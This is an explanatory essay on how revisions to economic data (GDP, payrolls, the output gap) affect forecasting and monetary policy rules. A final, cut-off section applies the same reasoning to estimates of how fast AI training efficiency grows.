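A forecasting method can look good only because it was tested on figures that nobody had at the time. Suppose someone in 2027 tests a nowcasting model on 2026. If the model's July forecast uses 2.5 percent as the previous quarter's growth, and that figure comes from a September update, the model is using data that wasn't available in July. Croushore and Stark cite a case where this mattered, involving the index of leading indicators, which combines series that are supposed to turn before the economy does. With the index as originally published, a model that included it forecast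 industrial production no better than one that used only past production. The index did seem somewhat useful for forecasting total output.

A proper real-time test therefore moves forward one date at a time. At each date, the researcher estimates the model using only that day's vintage of the data and stores the forecast. After the last date, the researcher compares the forecasts with later figures, and must specify which release those figures come from, because a model can predict the advance estimate well but the figure published five years later poorly.

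### News and noise

Whether a revision can be predicted depends on why the first estimate differs from the later one. If a statistical office has used all the information available, only new information can change its figure, and nobody can know in advance which way. Such a revision is called news. If instead the first figure equals the later one plus a random measurement error, perhaps because the first survey was small, the revision removes noise. This kind of revision is partly predictable, because an unusually high first figure probably contains a positive error and so will probably be revised down.

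Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, turned this distinction into a test. They reported most of it as correlations, but it is equivalent to running two regressions:

revision = a + b × first estimate + error

revision = c + d × final figure + error

If revisions are news, a and b are zero, because the first estimate doesn't help predict them. If they are noise, d is zero, because the measurement error is unrelated to the economy's actual growth.

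Some invented numbers show why. Let final growth have a variance of 16, and let the first estimate add an unrelated error with a variance of 4. First estimates then have a variance of 20, and

b = −4 / 20 = −0.2

When the first estimate is 5 points above average, the expected revision is 1 point downward. A user can correct for this by moving every first estimate a fifth of the way back toward the average, as a Kalman filter with a gain of 0.8 would.

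Now suppose the first estimate is an efficient forecast with a variance of 16, and later information adds an unrelated component with a variance of 4. Then b is zero and d is 4 / 20 = 0.2. Quarters with high final growth tended to be revised upward, but only someone who already knew the final figure could have used that pattern. Comparing the variances gives a further check, because later figures vary more than early ones under news and less under noise.

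Mankiw and Shapiro applied the test to US gross national product (GNP), then the headline measure of output, for the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. They compared four early estimates with the figures as they stood in February 1985, using series with constant definitions so that a change in what GNP included wouldn't count as a revision. The revisions were so large that if the estimate made 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, the 80 percent range for the final figure ran from −2.8 to +2.8 percent.

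The revisions were also close to pure news. When Mankiw and Shapiro regressed the total revision of real growth on the 15-day estimate, the slope b was −0.01. The standard deviations they report imply that d was about 0.24, almost exactly what pure news would give. The standard deviation of growth was also higher in the final figures (4.6 points) than in the earliest estimates (3.8 points). Interest rates, stock returns and the time of year didn't help predict the revisions.

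One small revision, between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was predictable and averaged above zero. The short sample is a larger concern. With 27 quarters in the regression, the standard error of b is about 0.1, so a slope of −0.2, as in the invented example, is about the smallest the regression could have detected. Data going back to 1968 also showed some predictability, which the paper attributes to imperfect corrections for changed definitions.

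In earlier work by Mankiw, Shapiro and David Runkle, early figures for the US money supply had failed the same test, and their revisions looked like noise. *News or Noise?* notes that BEA staff met before each release and adjusted the GNP figures by judgment, and suggests that the Federal Reserve, which both measured the money supply and tried to control it, may have been reluctant to adjust the raw numbers. If that explains the difference, whether a revision is news or noise depends less on what is being measured than on how the agency prepares its first figure.

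### Evidence against pure news

*Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved* (Aruoba, 2008) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a range of major US series. Revisions did not average zero, were large compared with the series themselves, and could be predicted from information available on the day of the first announcement. An earlier version of the paper adds that professional forecasters ignored this predictability, which would mean that using it could improve on their forecasts.

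Fixler and colleagues at the BEA still conclude that GDP revisions are mostly news, meaning that they come from new information, and they find no mean revision that differs significantly from zero. But a zero mean doesn't show whether revisions are news or noise, since measurement errors also average to zero. In the invented example of noise, the mean revision would be zero even though b is −0.2.

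Studies disagree even about the average revision. *How Data Revisions and Uncertainty Affect Monetary Policy* (Lubik and Titcomb, 2026), a Richmond Fed brief, finds that revisions have raised estimates of GDP growth by a statistically significant average of 0.45 percentage points since 1965 and 0.35 points since 1983. The BEA's average of zero may differ mostly because its study leaves out the 1980s and most of the 1990s. The BEA's result is also consistent with a modest bias, because with 96 quarters and a standard deviation of 1.56 points, the true average could plausibly be as much as 0.3 points above or below zero.

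Forecasters can correct for a bias only if it is stable, and the bias in advance GDP estimates doesn't seem stable. Adding 0.35 points to every advance estimate would have improved the estimates on average over the longer period, but would have made them too high on average from 1999 to 2022.

Comparing GDP with gross domestic income is another way to anticipate revisions, but not a dependable one. Gross domestic income adds up wages, profits and other incomes, and should equal GDP, but the BEA compiles it from largely different sources. Fixler and colleagues find that the average of the two measures is revised no more than either one, and often less. Before the 2024 update, GDP was estimated to have grown 2.1 percent a year from 2018 to 2023, and the average of the two measures 1.9 percent. The update raised both to 2.3 percent, so anyone who had lowered their estimate of GDP growth because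 incomes looked weaker had made it less accurate.

### The 2025 payroll benchmark

Revisions to employment figures offer better evidence of a predictable pattern. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the number of jobs each month from a survey of employers. Once a year it makes a benchmark revision, which corrects the level for March to match a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records.

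In September 2025 the BLS announced a preliminary benchmark revision of −911,000 jobs for March 2025, about 0.6 percent of all payroll employment. The final revision, published in February 2026, was −862,000 before seasonal adjustment and −898,000 after it. The preliminary figure was close to the final one, but it came almost six months after the month it corrected. One known weakness of the survey is that it can't reach new businesses until some time after they open, so the BLS has to estimate their hiring with a model based on past patterns.

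The final correction averages about 72,000 jobs a month over the twelve months to March 2025. An error of that size is unremarkable for a single month, since Lubik and Titcomb put the standard deviation of payroll revisions since 2000 at 106,000, with an average of only 800. But if monthly errors were independent, the standard deviation of their twelve-month total would be about 106,000 × √12, or 367,000. The actual total was more than twice that, because the errors mostly had the same sign.

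Lubik and Titcomb find this clustering in payroll revisions generally, but not in revisions to GDP or inflation. After a few downward payroll revisions, the next one is likely to be downward too. Small errors of the same sign matter far more for a level than for a monthly change because they accumulate. Anyone who tracks a quantity by adding up estimated growth since a base date will have the same problem.

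### How the Bank of England treats past GDP

The Bank of England's fan chart for GDP growth has long used shaded bands to show a range of possible values for past quarters as well as future ones, whereas most GDP charts draw the past as a single line. The bands for recent quarters show where the Bank thinks the official figures will end up after statisticians have finished revising them.

Cunningham, Eklund and colleagues set out a model for this purpose in *A State Space Approach to Extracting the Signal from Uncertain Data* (2012). True growth is a latent variable, and each published figure measures it with an error:

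published figure = true growth + bias + measurement error

The bias and variance of the error in a published growth figure shrink as the figure ages, and past vintages show how fast. Business surveys, which are hardly ever revised, serve as a second indicator of the same underlying growth. A Kalman filter then combines the surveys with the published figures.

Suppose the model's estimate of a quarter's growth has a variance of 1 before it uses the official figure. If the first release has an error variance of 1, the gain is 0.5, so the estimate moves halfway to the published number. If the figure for an older quarter has an error variance of 0.25, the gain is 0.8, and the estimate moves 80% of the way. When the first release shows weak growth but surveys are strong, the model predicts an upward revision. The predicted revision shrinks gradually as the official figure ages and its error variance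 falls.

If revisions correct noise in early GDP figures, a central bank is right to use surveys to shift the center of its uncertainty bands for past GDP away from the published number. If revisions were pure news, the published number would already include the information in the surveys, and the bands should be wide but centered on that number. The evidence for GDP is mixed, so a central bank has to check its own country's record before deciding how far to shift the center.

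### The output gap

Statisticians eventually receive the missing tax returns, which narrows the uncertainty around past GDP, but no such records exist for the output gap. Economists usually infer the sustainable level of output by drawing a smooth trend through past output, and treat the difference between actual output and that trend as the gap.

Estimates of sustainable output are least reliable at the end of the data. Suppose output rises by 3 points a year, from 100 to 112 over four years, and then reaches only 113 in the next year. The earlier trend points to 115, so the economy seems to be 2 points below what it can sustain, and a central bank might cut interest rates. Over the following three years, output rises to 114, 115 and 116. It then looks as if sustainable growth had fallen to 1 point a year and the gap had been zero when output was 113. The estimated gap changed even though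 no output figure was revised, because the later data made the slowdown look lasting rather than temporary.

Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much this matters for the United States. They took several standard ways of estimating the trend and computed the gap three times with each:

- A real-time estimate used only the vintage available at each date.
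- A "quasi-real" estimate used the latest revised data, but cut them off at the same date.
- A final estimate used the latest data for the whole period.

The first two differ only because statisticians revised the data. The second and third use the same data up to that date, so they differ only because later quarters changed the estimated trend.

The total revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. An estimate of −2 percent could easily become zero or −4 percent later. Data revisions contributed to this, but most of the revision came from uncertainty about the trend at the end of the sample. Policymakers would therefore still have made some of their mistakes about the gap with perfect GDP figures.

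Later evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Properties of the Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Edge and Rudd, 2016) examined the output gap estimates that the Fed's staff made at the time, using judgment and evidence such as unemployment and inflation. Estimates from the mid-1990s on were revised much less than earlier ones. The economy was also calmer in that period, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to the staff.

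Kamber, Morley and Wong (2018), in *Intuitive and Reliable Estimates of the Output Gap from a Beveridge-Nelson Filter*, instead define the trend as the level that output is forecast to reach once temporary movements have died out. The estimate for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, so later quarters can affect it only by changing the model's parameters. They also assume that shocks to the trend are small compared with the economy's other fluctuations. Their estimates of the output gap are revised much less than those from several common methods.

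Small revisions are weaker evidence of accuracy for gap estimates than for GDP. Later GDP figures use fuller records, so a small revision is some evidence that the first figure was accurate. A gap estimate can be stable merely because it relies on a fixed assumption about the trend that later data can do little to change. If the trend shifts, the estimate will stay wrong, and no revision will reveal the error. The same risk applies to estimates of training efficiency or any other latent variable.

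## How should policy respond to figures that will be revised?

On August 18, 1970, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee split six to six over whether to ease monetary policy further. Inflation was still above 4 percent, but staff forecasts implied that by the second quarter of 1971 output would be 5.5 to 6 percent below potential, its sustainable level. One governor called that shortfall unsatisfactory, and the committee eased. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) quotes the exchange from the committee's records. The forecast was accurate by the official estimates of potential output at the time, but those estimates were much too high.

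### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for setting the Fed's interest rate:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, all in percent. The first 2 is the assumed normal interest rate after subtracting inflation, and the second is the inflation target. The formula closely matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992, a period economists considered successful. Similar rules had also performed well in several models of the economy.

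Suppose inflation is 4 percent and output is exactly at potential. The rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 7 percent. If the published figures show an output gap of −4 percent, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 2 = 5 percent. The rate is two points too low because the rule multiplies the four-point error by 0.5.

If the error persists, so does the extra inflation. In the long run the interest rate minus inflation has to return to its normal value of 2, so i = 2 + π. The last two terms of the rule must then add up to zero, which means that

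π = 2 − y

If the Fed goes on believing that the gap is −4 when it is really zero, inflation settles at 6 percent instead of 2.

### What went wrong in the 1970s

Taylor later used revised data to compare his rule with the Fed's actual decisions in the 1970s. The Fed had kept rates well below what the rule prescribed, so it seemed that following the rule would have prevented the decade's high inflation. Orphanides repeated the comparison with the figures public at the time and found that the rule would have set rates close to the actual ones. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), he argued more generally that revised data can give a misleading picture of how policymakers behaved, because they were reacting to different figures.

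The error in the official output gap was about two points in 1969 and more than ten by 1975. This error alone lowered the interest rate the rule prescribed by one point at first and by more than five later. Early figures also understated inflation by over a point in the two years before it surged in 1974, which lowered the prescribed rate by another 1.5 points.

Most of the error in the output gap came from estimates of potential output. The economy had grown by 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969, and in 1970 government economists assumed potential output would grow by 4.3 percent a year. They cut that figure to 4 percent in 1974, 3.75 in 1976, 3.5 in 1977 and 3 in 1979, each time well after growth had slowed. They had also assumed unemployment could stay at 4 percent without raising inflation. Later estimates put this natural rate of unemployment at about 6 percent. By the rule of thumb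 then in use, each point of unemployment corresponded to three points of output, so this mistake accounted for about six points of the error. Early figures for actual output were too low, which may explain up to five points of the error in 1975.

Another explanation economists have offered for the inflation is that the Fed responded too weakly, raising its rate by less than inflation had risen. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, replied that this finding depends on revised data. Using the information the committee had at each meeting, he estimated that the Fed responded strongly to forecast inflation both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979.

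Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed for most of the 1970s, and Herbert Stein, of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, had both rejected the idea that higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment by the end of the 1960s. That weakens the explanation that officials accepted the decade's high inflation because they believed this idea. Stein later called the belief in a 4 percent natural rate of unemployment the council's most serious error. Oil prices contributed too, but inflation was already above 4 percent in 1970, three years before the oil embargo.

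These replies don't show that the error was unavoidable. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, quote an economist who wrote in 1970 that most of the profession put full employment at 4 to 5 percent unemployment. Using 5 percent would have removed about half of the Fed's six-point mistake. The Fed did anticipate one revision. Throughout 1976 it kept its rate about two points above what the Taylor rule gave with the published data. In January 1977 the government lowered its estimate of potential output for 1976 by four points, which justifies that difference at a coefficient of 0.5 on the output gap. We also can't fully tell from the records which officials believed the gap figures and which wanted low unemployment and found the figures convenient.

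Orphanides and Williams simulated how much inflation such an error can cause. In their model of the US economy, the natural rate of unemployment and the normal real interest rate both rise by 1.5 percentage points over two and a half years. Policymakers notice only gradually, and their error peaks at about one point. Under the Taylor rule, inflation climbs to 3 points above target. Under a rule fine-tuned on the assumption that policymakers know both rates, it climbs to nearly 7 points above target and is still almost 3 points too high after seven years. US inflation reached about 10 percent in the mid-1970s, so under the Taylor rule an error of this size would explain only part of it.

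### Certainty equivalence: act on the best estimate

The 1970s might suggest that a central bank should respond less to any figure it doubts. Under certain assumptions, that is wrong. Let x be the interest rate change the economy needs. The central bank doesn't know x, but has an unbiased estimate x̂ whose error has variance V. If it changes the rate by c, the expected squared miss is

(x̂ − c)² + V

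The bank's choice affects only the first term, which is smallest when c = x̂. A larger V makes the expected result worse but doesn't change the best decision. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the bank acts as if the estimate were certain to be right.

The result requires a quadratic loss, meaning that a miss of two points is four times as bad as a miss of one, and that misses in either direction are equally bad. The model must be linear, and the bank must know how strongly its interest rate affects the economy. It must also know how noisy its data are to compute the best estimate.

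Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy*, showed how this works when people's behavior depends on what they expect. The difficulty is circular. Inflation is evidence about potential output, but it also depends on what firms expect the central bank to do, which in turn depends on the bank's estimate of potential output. They solved this with a modified Kalman filter. In their example, the best policy satisfies

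inflation = −(λ/κ) × change in the estimated output gap

where λ is the weight the bank places on stabilizing output and κ is the effect of the gap on inflation. The formula is the same when the bank observes the gap perfectly, except that the true gap replaces the estimate.

Certainty equivalence applies to the best estimate, not to the published number. Suppose the true gap varies around zero with a variance of 4, and the published figure adds unrelated noise with the same variance. The gain is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so a published gap of −4 implies a best estimate of −2. A bank using Taylor's coefficient of 0.5 should then lower its rate by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, rather than the 2 points implied by the published figure. Its coefficient on the estimate is still 0.5, which makes its coefficient on the published figure 0.25. If revisions were pure news, the gain would be 1 and the full two-point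 cut would be right.

Svensson and Woodford presented this as a reply to Orphanides, who had argued that central banks do better when they ignore uncertain data on the output gap and respond only to inflation. In Svensson and Woodford's model, the weight on a noisy measure of potential output falls toward zero as the noise grows, and the bank then infers potential output from inflation. The two positions lead to similar decisions when the data are very bad, but ignoring the gap wastes information when the data are only moderately bad.

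When the central bank and the public have the same information, certainty equivalence also lets forecasters estimate the state of the economy without knowing the bank's goals, and lets policymakers choose their response without knowing how noisy the data are. Svensson and Woodford (2001), in *Indicator Variables for Optimal Policy under Asymmetric Information*, found that the two tasks can't be separated this way when the private sector knows things the policymaker doesn't. The best response to a given estimate still doesn't depend on how noisy the data are, but the estimate now depends on the policy.

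The assumption that the bank knows how noisy its data are is the hardest to defend. In the 1970s officials didn't know that their gap estimates could be ten points off. Orphanides and Williams work out what happens when the noise is itself uncertain. Take the example with two variances of 4, but let the noise have a standard deviation of either 1 or 3 instead of 2. Let the measure also pick up either half of the true gap or one and a half times it, with all these cases equally likely. The best weight on the published figure then becomes

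4 / (1.25 × 4 + 5) = 0.4

instead of 0.5. The bank should discount the figure further because it is unsure how much to trust it.

### Brainard's principle: move less when the effect is uncertain

In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), Brainard dropped a different assumption. He supposed that the policymaker doesn't know how strongly the instrument works. Let inflation be heading for x points above target, and let each point on the interest rate lower it by b points. The bank knows only that b has mean β and variance σ². If it raises the rate by r, and b is unrelated to other shocks, the expected squared miss is

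(x − βr)² + σ²r² + the variance of other shocks

The middle term is new. The more the bank moves its rate, the more uncertain the result becomes. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = (x / β) × 1 / (1 + σ²/β²)

The first factor is the rate rise the bank would choose if it knew that b was β. The second, the attenuation factor, is below 1 whenever b is uncertain. With x = 2, β = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the bank should raise its rate by 1.6 points instead of 2. Inflation will then be 0.4 points above target on average. Leaving other shocks aside, the expected squared miss falls from 1.0 to 0.8, because the reduction in variance is larger than the squared average miss.

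Brainard's factor depends on uncertainty about the effect of policy. Uncertainty about the current state of the economy adds a constant to the expected loss, like V in the previous example, so it gives the bank no further reason to respond less strongly once it has properly discounted its data.

Nor does every unknown parameter call for caution. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) extended Brainard's analysis to several periods and found that some kinds of parameter uncertainty can justify stronger action. An invented example shows how. Inflation is 2 points above target, and raising the rate by r immediately lowers this excess to 2 − r. In the next period the excess is a times as large. The bank wants to keep the squared excess small in both periods, but it also dislikes large rate changes, which cost it 2r². The expected loss is

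(1 + average of a²) × (2 − r)² + 2r²

If a is certainly 1, the best r is 1.0. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its average is still 1, but the average of a² is 2, and the best r rises to 1.2. The best policy removes more inflation now because any that remains may double.

### Difference rules: respond to changes

A central bank that can't trust its estimate of a level may still know how that level is changing. If the estimated gap is always wrong by the same amount e, the error cancels from the change:

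(yₜ + e) − (yₜ₋₁ + e) = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

Orphanides and Williams built a rule on this idea. It uses the unemployment rate, which the government measures directly, and requires no estimate of either natural rate. With the coefficients that worked best in their main model, the rule is

iₜ = iₜ₋₁ + 0.35(πₜ − target) − 5.96(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)

where u is the unemployment rate and t counts quarters. If inflation is one point above target and unemployment has risen by 0.1 points, the interest rate changes by 0.35 − 0.60, a cut of about a quarter of a point.

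They compared this rule with several others in a model estimated on US data from 1969 to 2002. The loss combines the variances of inflation, of unemployment around its natural rate, and of changes in the interest rate. The columns differ in how badly policymakers misjudge the natural rates. At 0, policymakers know the rates exactly, and at 1, they make the errors that the correct statistical model would produce. At 2, the errors are about what a common but wrong method would produce, and at 3, they also reflect further uncertainty about the model's parameters.

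| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Taylor-type rule tuned for no errors | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 | 85.05 |
| Taylor-type rule tuned for errors of size 1 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.76 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The rule tuned for no errors is slightly better than the Taylor rule in the first column and far worse in the others. Janet Yellen explained why in a comment on Orphanides and Williams. In the long run, a one-point error in estimating the natural rate of unemployment moves inflation away from its target by the ratio of the rule's unemployment coefficient to its inflation coefficient. That ratio is 2 for the Taylor rule in this model and about 12 for the tuned rule, which responds strongly to unemployment and weakly to inflation. Under the difference rule, inflation can't stay above target in this way, because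 the interest rate keeps rising until inflation comes down.

Underestimating the errors also does more harm than overestimating them. Preparing for errors of size 1 when there are none raises the loss from 1.54 to 2.02, while preparing for none when they are of size 1 raises it from 2.56 to 11.11. Orphanides and Williams conclude that a central bank unsure of its own accuracy should act as if its data were worse than it thinks. When they treated all error sizes between 0 and 2 as equally likely, the best rule was closer to the one for size 2 than to the one for the average size, 1.

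The difference rule did much worse in a model where people form expectations only from the past. With no errors, its loss was 5.13, compared with 2.19 for a rule tuned for that case. It became the better choice only when errors reached size 3. Its advantage in the main model comes partly from expectations. If people know that the bank changes its rate gradually and persistently, a small rise today leads them to expect further rises, and long-term interest rates move at once. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) found that difference rules performed well across four models while more complicated rules did not, but all four models assumed forward-looking expectations.

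Yellen also worried about overshooting. In late 1994 the Fed's committee was inclined to keep raising rates until it saw signs of a slowdown. Because policy works with a delay, it could easily have raised them too far. Under the Taylor rule, which gives a level for the rate, they would have stopped rising at around 6 percent. The difference rule gives no stopping point. Yellen calculated that it would have taken rates into double digits by 1996 if applied to 1990s data, although she acknowledged that the economy would have responded along the way. Jonathan Parker, the other discussant, objected that economists should try harder to estimate the natural rates before giving up on them. For instance, an estimate based on the age structure of the workforce had changed little between its real-time and later versions.

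A difference rule also protects only against a constant error. Suppose a central bank responds to changes in the estimated output gap with Taylor's coefficient of 0.5. From 1969 to 1975 the error in the gap grew by about eight points, or a third of a point each quarter. Each quarter's error would have pushed the bank's rate about another 0.17 points too low. After six years the rate would have been four points too low, the same as under the Taylor rule with an eight-point error in the gap. The rule in the table avoids this problem because it uses measured unemployment, not because it responds only to changes.

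### Robust control and unequal costs

All the averages so far require probabilities. Robust control, a method economists borrowed from engineering, is for policymakers who can list what might be true but can't say how likely each possibility is. They choose the action whose worst result is least bad.

In Brainard's example, suppose that each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and inflation is again heading for 2 points above target:

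| Rate increase | Miss if the effect is 0.5 | Miss if the effect is 1.5 | Worst squared miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | 1.2 too high | 0.4 too low | 1.44 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 points | 1.0 too high | 1.0 too low | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A bank that considers the two effects equally likely should choose an increase of 1.6, the value Brainard's formula gives. A bank that wants to limit the worst case should choose 2.0, as it would if it were certain that the effect was 1. In the example with persistent inflation, the worst case is that any remaining excess doubles, and guarding against it raises the best increase from 1.2 to about 1.4.

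Guarding against the worst case can mean responding less to a variable the central bank can't trust and more to one it can measure. Orphanides and Williams find that, for a policymaker who knows nothing about the size of the errors in the natural rates, robust control leads to the difference rule, which ignores the estimated unemployment gap. The ordinary Taylor-type rules in their table shift in the same direction. When they tune the rule for errors of size 1 instead of none, the coefficient on the unemployment gap falls from 3.81 to 1.23, while the one on inflation rises from 0.31 to 1.37.

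The result of robust control depends heavily on which possibilities the policymaker includes. If the range in the example ran from 0.1 to 1.9, the interest rate would have almost no effect at the lower end, and the policymaker would have to decide whether that is a serious possibility. Even policymakers who refuse to assign probabilities have to judge which possibilities are serious when they set the range.

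Sometimes the probabilities are clear enough but the costs are unequal. Suppose that each point by which the interest rate is too low costs three times as much as each point by which it is too high. Raising the rate slightly saves 3 if the rate is still too low and costs 1 if it is already too high. If p is the probability that the rate is already high enough, the bank should keep raising it until

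3 × (1 − p) = p

which gives p = 0.75. It should therefore choose a rate that has a 75 percent chance of being high enough, not the average estimate. If the increase needed is normally distributed around 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, the best choice is about 2.7 points. If the standard deviation is 2, it is about 3.3. Here doubt about the data does change the decision, because the loss is no longer quadratic, and more doubt calls for a larger move.

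### Which answer applies

Certainty equivalence and Brainard's principle can apply to the same decision. If a noisy indicator shows inflation heading for 4 points above target and the gain is 0.5, the best estimate is 2 points above target. If the effect of the interest rate is also uncertain, the bank multiplies that estimate by 0.8, using the earlier numbers, and raises its rate by 1.6 points. The gain corrects for uncertainty about the data, and the 0.8 corrects for uncertainty about the rate's effect. If raising the rate too much would do more harm than raising it too little, the bank would then choose a smaller increase, and in the opposite case a larger one.

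Svensson and Woodford disagree with Orphanides and Williams about how well a central bank can know the errors in its own figures. A bank with a long, stable record of revisions can estimate how noisy its figures are and weight them accordingly. After a change in the economy like the one around 1970, the old record makes the figures look more reliable than they are, and a rule that relies less on them is safer. The same question arises when a regulator sets a compute threshold from uncertain estimates of AI efficiency.

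Central bankers combine these approaches without strictly following any of them. In October 2025, when a government shutdown had stopped most US economic statistics, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, compared the situation to driving in fog, where a driver slows down. Under certainty equivalence, poor data alone are not a reason to slow down. But without new data a central bank has less reason to change its estimate, and it may prefer to wait if better figures will arrive before its next decision.

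At his press conference on December 10, 2025, Powell went further and corrected a published figure. Official data showed that employers had added about 40,000 jobs a month since April. He said the Fed thought this was about 60,000 too high, which would mean the economy was losing about 20,000 jobs a month. The committee cut its interest rate by a quarter of a point that day, without waiting for the statisticians to revise the data.

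## How is AI training efficiency estimated, and how have the estimates changed?

Powell had a long record of payroll revisions to draw on, but a regulator estimating AI training efficiency has only a handful of research papers and online analyses, published since 2020, that use different methods. Their figures were not meant to form a series, but arranging them by date, like vintages of GDP data, still shows how much the best available estimate has moved, and sometimes why.

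### The first estimates

The most direct method is to rebuild newer models and measure how much compute they need to match an old one. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They found that the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold by 2019 (recounted in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Efficiency therefore doubled about every 16 months, so g, the factor by which it grows each year, was about 1.7.

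Ho and colleagues wanted a figure for language models and used statistics instead of retraining. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and recorded each model's size, the amount of text used to train it and how well it predicted standard test texts. Then they fitted an equation of this form:

loss = (A / N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−qt)

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, and D is the amount of training text. The first term is the error that comes from a model being too small, and the second is the error that comes from too little text. Both terms also shrink with t, the time in years, even when N and D stay the same. That decline is the algorithmic progress. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of the two kinds of efficiency add up:

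growth rate of training efficiency = p/α + q/β

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In annual terms, g is about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a similar halving time, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

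Ho and colleagues published the paper in March 2024, a few months after their data ended. But their estimate is an average over 2012 to 2023, and the middle of that period was about six years before publication. They also looked for a speed-up and found faster progress after every cutoff year they tried, though usually only slightly faster, and they had too little data to reliably detect a small change.

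Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but they were wary of this number because nothing in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

### Why the gain depends on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, and reversed one innovation at a time to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Going back to an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, increased it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give, so their effects partly overlap.

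Some innovations were hard to test this way, including better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Including rough estimates for these from other papers, the total was about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the training runs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that at about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, switching to transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. All other improvements together contributed a factor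 of 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year.

An invented example shows what this does to an efficiency figure. Suppose a new design appears in 2017. It cuts the compute for a small task to a tenth, and the gain doubles each time the task requires ten times as much compute:

| Compute with the old design | Gain | Compute with the new design |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 10 | 10^18 |
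| 10^20 | 20 | 5 × 10^18 |
| 10^21 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 | 80 | 1.25 × 10^20 |

A regulator who has only the figure from small experiments, 10, will think that the task in the last row still takes 10^21 FLOP. It actually takes an eighth of that, so a threshold based on this figure will be eight times too high. A regulator who applies the factor of 80 to the first row will overestimate what small developers can do.

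The example also produces apparent progress where there is none. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. Someone who compares each year's models with the old design will therefore see the gain double every 20 months, even though nobody in the example has invented anything since 2017. In a real case from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

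If this is right, limits on the size of training runs would also slow the growth of efficiency, and developers with small budgets have gained much less than the headline figures. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold. Davidson doubts the problem distorts AI companies' own figures much, because he guesses they compare each new method with one only a few months old. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

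The experiments were much smaller than the runs that regulators care about. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is an extrapolation to runs tens of thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two fitted slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, which includes the 22,000 they set out to explain. As annual rates, that range is only 1.8 to 2.6.

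Researchers can also arrive at similar annual rates but attribute them to different causes. Ho and colleagues estimated that transformers contributed a factor of about 7, with an interval of 3 to 46, and attributed most of the gain to other innovations. In the later experiments, transformers account for most of the gain.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training, such as how to solve problems step by step. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, do capture this, but models soon outgrow them, so few tests cover both old and new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting models and tests on a single scale:

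score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, s measures how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The data covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, and the paper appeared in December 2025, soon after the newest models it covered.

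To get from capability to efficiency, the paper uses a second equation:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

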